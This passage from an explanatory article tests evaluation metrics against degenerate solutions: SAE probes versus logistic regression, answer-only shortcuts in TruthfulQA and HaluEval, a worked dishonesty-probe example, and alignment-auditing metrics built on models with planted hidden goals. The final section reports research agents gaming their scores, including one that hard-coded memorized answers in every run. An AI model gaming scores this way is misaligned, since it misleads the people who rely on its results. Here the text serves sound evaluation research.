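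### Probing without a sparse autoencoder

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs help with probing, another practical task. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Their SAE probes were sparse probes that used logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents. As baselines, they trained logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour method, decision trees and a small neural network on the ordinary activations, and logistic regression on a compressed version of those activations.

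With so many methods and datasets, some SAE probe will beat the baselines somewhere by luck. The team therefore imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. On each dataset, they picked the method with the best score on separate validation data and recorded its score on the test data. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with the SAE probes added:

gain from SAEs = test score of the choice with SAEs − test score of the choice without them

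The gain can be negative. In an invented example, logistic regression gets 0.90 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data, while an SAE probe gets 0.91 and 0.87. The procedure selects the SAE probe for its higher validation score, and the test score falls by 0.01. Under ordinary conditions, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score went down slightly.

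With plenty of balanced data, any reasonable probe can learn the concept, so ordinary conditions may be too easy to reveal an advantage. If SAE latents correspond to concepts, they should help most when data are poor. The team therefore tried as few as 2 training examples, classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, and wrong labels for up to half of the training data. None of these conditions gave the SAE probes an advantage on average.

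They also trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on another. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the team translated the texts into French. It wasn't active at all on the French phrase, although its description, "mentions of living rooms", would have led a reader to expect it to be.

This fits the first diagnosis, because the task is to predict labels and logistic regression does predict them. SAEs can lose to a simple probe even when the labels are the true features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which used artificial activations with known features, logistic regression detected those features with an average F1 score of 0.974 (1 is perfect), while the best SAE reached about 0.88. This is evidence against the explanation that SAEs lost on the 113 concepts because the network doesn't use them, which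 would leave even a perfect SAE with no latents for them.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a weak baseline can make SAEs look good. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. In Kantamneni et al.'s main experiments, which used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. When the SAE probes could use the whole text, they won on 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. Once the baseline could also use the whole text, through a probe that learns which tokens to weight, the SAE probes won on 8.7%.

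Other studies have reported better results for SAE probes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, finds that these results don't necessarily contradict Kantamneni's, because the studies differ in their latents, classifiers, baselines and ways of combining tokens. It warns against attributing the disagreement to any one of these differences.

SAEs could also have other uses despite the tie in accuracy. Using a latent for ungrammatical text, the team noticed sentences in a well-known grammar dataset whose labels seemed wrong. Logistic regression identified such sentences too. But where the majority vote of three language models disagreed with the dataset's labels, the single latent agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. This is one case on one dataset, but an average over 113 datasets would hide the advantage.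 Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as one data point rather than a verdict on SAEs.

Another latent exposed a fault in a dataset for telling human text from AI text. It separated the two fairly well (AUROC 0.82), although it responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Checking only the last character doesn't measure whether a human or an AI wrote the text, so the second diagnosis applies to this dataset.

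### Passing a truthfulness test without the questions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, for example about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Models were meant to answer in their own words, but there was also a multiple-choice version, which originally measured the probability a model assigned to each option separately. Later users often showed the model all the options together and asked it to pick one, so the model could compare them.

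Alex Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, examined 256 of the multiple-choice questions and found two rules that help a test-taker who can't see the question. The first is to eliminate any option that would make another option true as well, since only one can be correct. The second is to pick the odd one out. One item asks whether water can become wine. Shortened, its options are:

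1. No.
2. Yes, through miracles.
3. Yes, Jesus did it.
4. Yes.

If option 2 or option 3 were true, option 4 would be true too, so the first rule eliminates both. That leaves options 1 and 4, so a guess between them would be right half the time. The second rule selects option 1, the only "no", which is correct. Neither rule requires any knowledge of chemistry or religion.

Turner combined the rules by guessing among whichever set of remaining options was smaller. By Turner's count, this should get 79.6% of the questions right, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. The best published result at the time was 80.8%, and GPT-4 had scored 60% when it came out. Turner also built a working version, in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the two rules without seeing the questions and got 66.6% right.

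The 79.6% depends on Turner's own labelling of the questions, and a colleague, Alex Cloud, pointed out a logical flaw in how Turner had originally applied the first rule. Turner didn't relabel all 256 questions, and acknowledges that 79.6% may be slightly too high. Turner also lowered the share of questions that the first rule alone settles from 38.2% in an earlier draft to "at least 25%". The 66.6% is more reliable because it comes from running a program and comparing its choices with the correct answers.

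These rules are degenerate solutions if the target property is knowing which common beliefs are false. A model that scores 65% on this version may know a lot about which ones are false, or nothing. The result doesn't show that real models use the rules, and the TruthfulQA team replied that models probably hadn't used them when answering without worked examples.

The team made a new version in which each question has one correct and one incorrect answer, similar in form and length where possible. Models' scores on the two versions tracked each other closely, and nearly all models did better on the new one. The team argued that capable models should have done better on the old version if its extra options had been giving answers away.

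This is good evidence against heavy use of the rules. A model that relied on them entirely would drop from as much as 79.6% to about 50%, because there is no odd one out when there are only two options. It is weaker evidence against light use, since guessing gets 50% on the new version and only 22.4% on the old one, so most models would improve anyway. The team recommends the new version because future models might exploit the old one. Models that see worked examples are a particular concern, since they could learn the rules from those examples.

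### The new version leaks too

The new version has other shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the two options without seeing the question. After training on half of the items, it got 83% of the other half right.

It isn't clear which diagnosis this supports. TruthfulQA's answers are often full sentences, and someone who reads "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis" can recognize the misconception without seeing the question. Qwen may have done the same, in which case part of the 83% reflects real knowledge. A language model that sees only the answers is therefore not a clearly degenerate solution for this test.

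Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used a cleaner trivial method. Their classifier receives only six numbers for each answer: whether it starts with a negation, its number of negations, amount of hedging, word count, average word length, and variety of words. These numbers don't identify the answer's topic, yet the classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly. Negation accounts for most of this, since about 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

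Namjoo and colleagues point out that this pattern is partly legitimate. The questions are about misconceptions, so "no" is often the right answer. Habitually answering "no" will score well on any test made up entirely of misconceptions unless the test is balanced with questions whose answer is "yes".

They also removed pairs of answers that strengthened the pattern until the six numbers were nearly useless, leaving 476 of the 790 pairs. The classifier then scored 52.2%. Fourteen language models ranked roughly as they had on the full test, with a rank correlation of 0.915. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915, so the cleaning may have changed the ranking slightly or not at all. This fits the TruthfulQA team's view that models didn't get their scores mainly from shortcuts.

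The leak does more harm when people use the test as training data. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of nine models, using either the full set or the cleaned one, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedging and extra length. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% after training on the full set, far below guessing, and 45.0% after training on the cleaned set. On new pairs written naturally, it scored 63.4% and 61.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who tested only on natural pairs would not have noticed how much the classifier relied on style.

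Removing one shortcut from a test can leave others. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Without special training, models that see only the answer options do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But after Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen on the options, it got 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. Likewise, the 52.2% on the cleaned TruthfulQA applies only to those six numbers and doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

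### Spotting hallucinations by their length

Namjoo and colleagues audited 14 tests and found the strongest shortcut in *HaluEval* (2023), which measures whether a model can recognize hallucinations, meaning plausible but made-up statements. In one part of the test, a model sees background knowledge, a question and a proposed answer, and has to judge whether the answer is made up. ChatGPT wrote the made-up answers, which average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the correct ones.

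Mark Kurzeja noticed the difference in length, and for Turner's post he and Turner tried a rule that labels an answer as made up if it is longer than 27 characters. The rule was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5. Similar rules also beat GPT-3.5 on HaluEval's dialogues, by 82.6% to 72.4%, and on its summaries, by 67.4% to 58.5%. Kurzeja and Turner chose each threshold to fit the data, but a single threshold leaves little room for overfitting.

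GPT-3.5's low score suggests that it made little or no use of length. The rule still makes the test a poor guide to progress, because a new detector that scored 90% might have learned to recognize hallucinations or to count characters. The problem has also spread to a later test, HaluBench, which took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval.

### Letting the model write its own answer

To remove shortcuts between options, Chandak and colleagues recommend replacing multiple choice with *answer matching*, in which the model answers in its own words and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. They tested this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check reliably. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with that program and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, a small matching model scored 0.97 and multiple choice scored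 0.26. Most of the errors in multiple choice came from giving credit to models that couldn't produce the answer themselves.

TruthfulQA's original test used free-form answers, which allow a different degenerate solution. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a program that always prints "No comment" is perfectly truthful, just as the program that refuses everything is perfectly safe. They anticipated this and also had people judge whether each answer was informative. The "No comment" program would score 100% for true answers but 0% for answers that are both true and informative. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, scored 58% and 21%, and a human participant scored 94% and 87%.

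## How can researchers test a metric of their own before relying on it?

Testing a metric with degenerate solutions often takes little work, because the solutions are simple and the scoring code already exists. It is harder to think of the right solutions and to decide in advance what their scores would mean.

### A procedure

1. **Write down the target property** in a sentence or two, including what doesn't count as having it.
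2. **List what could produce a high score without it.** Common candidates are information in the input alone, luck, choosing the best of many attempts, and doing nothing.
3. **Build the cheapest solution for each item on the list.** Some come ready-made, such as the null encoder in Joshi and colleagues' checklist or the frozen baselines for sparse autoencoders (SAEs).
4. **Decide what gap would count.** State how far the real method must be ahead of each degenerate solution, and how certain that lead must be.
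5. **Run everything through the full pipeline.** A degenerate solution should get the same fitting, filtering and selection as the real method. Run a positive control too, if one exists.
6. **Respond to the result.** If a degenerate solution comes too close, repair the metric, add a second one that catches it, or make a narrower claim.

Step 4 comes before step 5 because almost any gap can seem large enough to someone who has already seen it and wants the method to work.

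### A probe for dishonesty

Suppose a team trains a linear probe to detect when a language model is being dishonest, using the 4,096 activations at one layer. The team trains the probe on 100 of the model's texts and tests it on another 100, with each set half honest and half dishonest. It measures performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe ranks a random dishonest text above a random honest one. The probe gets 0.85 on the test texts.

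The team writes down its target property, which is that the probe gives a text a high score because the model is asserting something it believes to be false, not because of how the text is written. A word count can't have this property, so here the word count is a degenerate solution and not just a trivial baseline.

**Text length.** Say the dishonest texts average 60 words and the honest ones 45, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group. If the lengths follow a normal distribution, ranking the texts by length gives

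AUROC = Φ(15 / (√2 × 15)) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. More than two thirds of the probe's lead over guessing is therefore available to a program that only counts words.

The team shuffles the labels within each set of texts and trains a new probe. This probe scores 1.00 on the training texts, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can almost always separate 100 texts into any two groups. On the test texts it scores about 0.50. The team can repeat this 99 times and count how often a shuffled run scores as well as the real one, as in Méloux and colleagues' test with random networks.

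Shuffling the labels can't reveal the problem with length, because it breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including length. A probe that measured only length would get 0.76 with the real labels and 0.50 with shuffled ones, so it would pass the test.

**The best of 1,000 random directions.** This time the team trains nothing. It draws 1,000 random directions, scores each one on the 100 training texts and keeps the best. If the activations have nothing to do with the labels, a single direction has an average AUROC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of

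√((50 + 50 + 1) / (12 × 50 × 50)) ≈ 0.058

The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best direction scores about 0.5 + 3.24 × 0.058 ≈ 0.69. A single direction chosen in advance would score that high by luck only about 6 times in 10,000, so the result would look impressive to anyone who didn't know that 999 other directions had been tried.

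Scoring the direction on new texts that weren't used to choose it removes this advantage, so its expected score is 0.5 again. It will still exceed 0.6 about 4% of the time because of ordinary noise.

| Method | Expected AUROC on the texts used to fit or choose it | On new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Text length | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions, labels shuffled | 0.69 | 0.50 |

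The last row assumes that the directions are independent. In real networks, a few dimensions often account for much of the variation in the activations, so the scores of different directions are correlated and the best score is usually lower than in that row. With the real labels, the best score could also be higher, and stay high on new texts, if length affects many of the activations. The team should therefore run the test instead of relying on the formula.

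The test texts stop being new once the team uses them to make choices. If it trains a probe on each of 30 layers and reports the best test score, it should do the same with the shuffled labels. The null score then rises from 0.50 to as much as 0.62. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this kind of bias in a comparison between AI research agents and people. The agents' score is the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones, so it is probably somewhat too high.

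Testing on new texts from the same source doesn't rule out length either, because the dishonest texts are still longer. Suppose the team decided beforehand that the probe must beat length by at least 0.10. The gap is 0.09, so the probe fails, and the team may be tempted to lower the threshold to 0.08. But with 50 texts per class, a gap of 0.09 could easily be due to chance, because its standard deviation is about 0.06 if the errors in the two scores are independent. The team would need about 200 texts per class to halve that.

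To repair the metric, the team can collect a new test set in which every dishonest text is paired with an honest one of nearly the same length. Scoring texts by length alone should then give about 0.5. If the probe gets 0.72, almost four standard deviations above chance, it detects something besides length, though less than its original 0.85 suggested.

Researchers could interpret the 0.72 by running a positive control, such as a program that compares each text with the model's answer to the same question when the model has no reason to lie. If this program scored only 0.75, the labels would be suspect, and researchers could not expect any probe to do much better.

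A second metric could use texts that reverse the usual pattern, such as short lies and long honest answers. Namjoo and colleagues used this kind of test to expose classifiers that relied on style. If the team can't collect new texts, it can still claim only that the probe separates these particular honest and dishonest texts, perhaps partly by their length.

### Explanations that are too broad

Researchers have begun to publish tests like these for their own measures. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) try to explain when a single weight in a language model matters. They set the weight to zero, which usually makes the model's predictions slightly worse. Another language model then writes a short rule for the tokens where this happens, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".

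To score the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies and measure what share of the damage this undoes, called the *recovery*. They then restore it only where the rule does not apply, which gives the *inverse*:

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

A rule needs a score of at least 0.75 to count as an explanation. But a rule that applies to every token gets a perfect score, because its recovery is 1 and its inverse is 0, even though it explains nothing. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject any rule that applies to more than half of the tokens.

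They also worked out the score of a random rule. A rule that applies to a random share p of the tokens should undo about p of the damage, and the remaining tokens should undo about 1 − p. The rule's score is therefore about p, which is at most 0.5, well below 0.75.

This bound is reassuring but incomplete, because it rests on an argument without an experiment and gives the average for one rule, while the pipeline keeps the best of 100. Suppose a weight's effect is spread equally over just 20 tokens. A random rule that applies to half of all tokens has about a 2% chance of covering at least 15 of those 20 and so reaching 0.75. The best of 100 such rules would reach 0.75 about 88% of the time. Rules written by a language model aren't random in this way, but the calculation shows why the degenerate solution needs as many attempts as the real method.

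Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim deal with this by scoring each chosen rule again on new text. The table shows the share of weights with a passing rule in two models, a sparse model in which training forced most weights to zero and the ordinary Pythia-70m. For the last column, a rule passed only if its average score over ten further pieces of text was high and reliably better than a baseline for weights without an explanation.

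| Model | Text used to choose the rule | New text | Ten further texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Almost all the apparent explanations in Pythia depended on the text used to find or test them, but a substantial share of those in the sparse model did not.

The same metric can also miss a good explanation. One weight helps the sparse model close quotation marks, so its role depends on whether a quotation is already open. The best rule scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when they could also refer to the eight tokens before it. A low score may therefore mean only that the permitted rules can't express what the weight does.

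### Components that repeat one another

A set of good explanations can still describe a network poorly if most of them are copies of one another. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split a network's weight matrices into thousands of components. To test whether a component has a clear meaning, they give a language model four passages in which the component is active and one from another component. The language model has to pick the odd one out, and random guessing scores 0.2.

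Cao and colleagues point out that this score can't measure redundancy. They warn that it could be high even if every component meant the same thing. They therefore also measure how much the components overlap. For two components that are active on the sets of tokens A and B, the overlap is

overlap = (number of tokens in both A and B) / (number of tokens in A or B or both)

The overlap is 0 if the two sets have no tokens in common and 1 if they are identical. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, their method scored 0.62 on the odd-one-out test with an average overlap of 0.03. An earlier method scored 0.20, no better than guessing, with an overlap of 0.44.

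The concern is sound, but their example is not, because if all the components meant the same thing, the odd passage would look like the other four and the score would fall to about 0.2. A more dangerous set would have 36,864 components, the number they used for Gemma, but only 100 different meanings. The odd passage would come from a component with the same meaning only about 1% of the time, so the score would barely fall.

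The average overlap would miss this set too. If the 100 meanings involve entirely different tokens, about 1% of pairs are copies with an overlap of 1, and the rest have an overlap of 0. The average is then 0.01, better than the 0.03 for Cao and colleagues' own method. Measuring each component's overlap with its closest match would reveal the copies. A second metric therefore needs to be tested on its own degenerate solutions, including the one that prompted researchers to add it.

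### A winner with almost no working parts

*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from computational biology in which a degenerate solution that nobody had built on purpose scored best. The team wanted to choose the best of 48 trained networks for use on data unlike the training data. The usual method is to choose the network with the lowest error on validation data, but validation data often resemble the training data. The team therefore tried choosing the network with the lowest value of a new signal, roughly the average squared activation of its hidden units.

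On one task, predicting how well variants of an enzyme work, using the signal to select a network typically produced one that was useless for finding the better variants. In the typical selected network, 99.8% of the hidden units were dead, meaning that they output zero for every training example the team checked. Such a network gives nearly the same prediction for every variant. Yet the signal beat the usual method in all 20 repetitions of the experiment, with a median improvement in squared error of 1.39.

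The signal favours dead networks by design, because a network with no activity has the lowest possible value. The error measure also favoured them on this task. A one-line program that always predicts the average of the training data has an error of 1.145, the same as the median for the networks the signal chose. The best available network typically had an error of 1.13, and the one chosen with validation data had 2.54. Running the program at the start would have shown that ignoring the input was almost the best strategy.

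Nagarsekar and colleagues repeated the comparison after excluding networks that gave constant predictions or had more than half their units dead. The improvement shrank to 0.36 and was no longer statistically significant. Excluding only the constant networks made no difference, because the signal then selected networks with 96% of their units dead, whose predictions varied by about 0.00001. The team set these exclusion rules after seeing the suspicious result, so it still treats the unfiltered comparison as its main analysis.

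On another protein task, many networks had dead units, but always predicting the average gave a larger error than any selection method did. The same signal can therefore reward a degenerate solution on one task but not another, so researchers have to repeat the test for each task.

### Are bad metrics worse than none?

Testing a metric makes sense only if having one is a good idea, and alignment researchers disagree about that. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks (2025) argues that the field suffers from not having numbers it can trust. People who design network architectures, for example, can check whether a new design predicts text better, while alignment researchers often have to publish a paper and see how others receive it. According to Marks, this makes it hard for newcomers to know what to work on and gives a few prominent people too much influence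 over what counts as progress.

In Marks's proposed metric, AI agents investigate a model in which researchers have planted a flaw, such as a hidden goal. A new tool scores well if the agents find the flaw more often with the tool than without it. Researchers could use the metric during a project to measure whether their tool helps.

Richard Ngo objected in the comments that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", because they mislead people. Ngo argues more broadly that great science produces new concepts, and that nobody can compare these with the old ones using a number chosen in advance. If physicists after Galileo had focused on improving some agreed number, Ngo argues, they would have missed most later discoveries, because they couldn't have known which number to choose. Ngo concludes that young researchers should learn to judge research themselves instead of optimizing someone else's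 proxy.

Marks strongly agreed that bad metrics are worse than none and denied wanting more metrics in general. The remaining disagreement is about whether this metric is good and whether anyone can design a good one yet.

Other commenters raised more specific doubts. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models would differ too much from the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at hiding their aims, so simply questioning them works better than it would on the systems Greenblatt fears most. Fabien Roger expected most tools to succeed on a given test model either almost always or almost never, which would make small improvements in an average score uninformative. Roger thought building good test models was the most valuable part of the work.

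Degenerate solutions can help settle part of this dispute. For Marks's metric, one would be an agent that guesses common flaws, such as flattering the user, without ever examining the model. If it often guessed right, the metric would be measuring how predictable the planted flaws are. Marks also warns that people who know the flaw may unintentionally steer the agent towards it while setting up the agent. Marks's team had only one model suited to open-ended investigations and used it both to improve the agents and to test them, which is the same mistake as choosing a direction and scoring it on the same texts.

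Such tests don't address Ngo's broader argument. A metric could give every degenerate solution a low score and every sound one a high score, and still keep people working on a question that a better theory would have replaced.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of direction at Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Neel Nanda warns that researchers fool themselves very easily. The team lets people follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally two weeks. They then look for an objective task that can show whether they have found something true and useful. If they can't find one, they try another approach or problem.

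Nanda's advice on baselines comes from the team's experience with SAEs. SAEs did worse than simple probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted, but did well when researchers didn't know what was happening in a model and needed ideas. A baseline therefore tests a method only for the uses they share. The team with the dishonesty probe knows its concept, so it should compare the probe with the simplest alternatives, including asking the model whether it lied. That comparison would be little help in judging a tool meant to discover kinds of deception nobody has thought of.

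### Costs and blind spots

These tests vary widely in how much compute they need. Shuffling labels and retraining a linear probe usually takes seconds, while a frozen baseline for an SAE requires training another SAE. Nagarsekar and colleagues saved every network's predictions and recorded dead units from the beginning, so they could investigate the suspicious result without retraining anything.

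Positive controls can take much more work. Marks estimates that one test model with a planted flaw took 8 to 12 person-months, about 30% of which went into developing the technique for planting the flaw. Another model of similar quality might now take 1.5 to 3 person-months. This much work is reasonable for a metric that many teams will use to decide what to work on, but too much for one that a single team will use once. For a small project, it makes sense to start with tests that take an afternoon.

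People can also build only the degenerate solutions they think of, which is a harder limit to overcome. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) distinguishes exploits that would work on almost any task, such as deleting the losing runs, from those that depend on how one task is scored. For example, if a grader takes the last number in a text as the answer, a program can always print the same number instead of working the answer out. Anyone can list the general exploits and reuse the list. To spot the task-specific ones, people need to know what real progress on the task would look like, which may be what they hoped to learn from the metric.

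Researchers may uncover more exploits by asking someone who didn't design the metric to cheat on it, and by examining the highest-scoring solutions before trusting them. Automated research agents also find some exploits without being asked. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods from their agents as cheating, and 26 of these only reran the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two coding agents could see their scores as they worked. Only one of them wrote memorized answers into its program, and it did so in all three of its runs.
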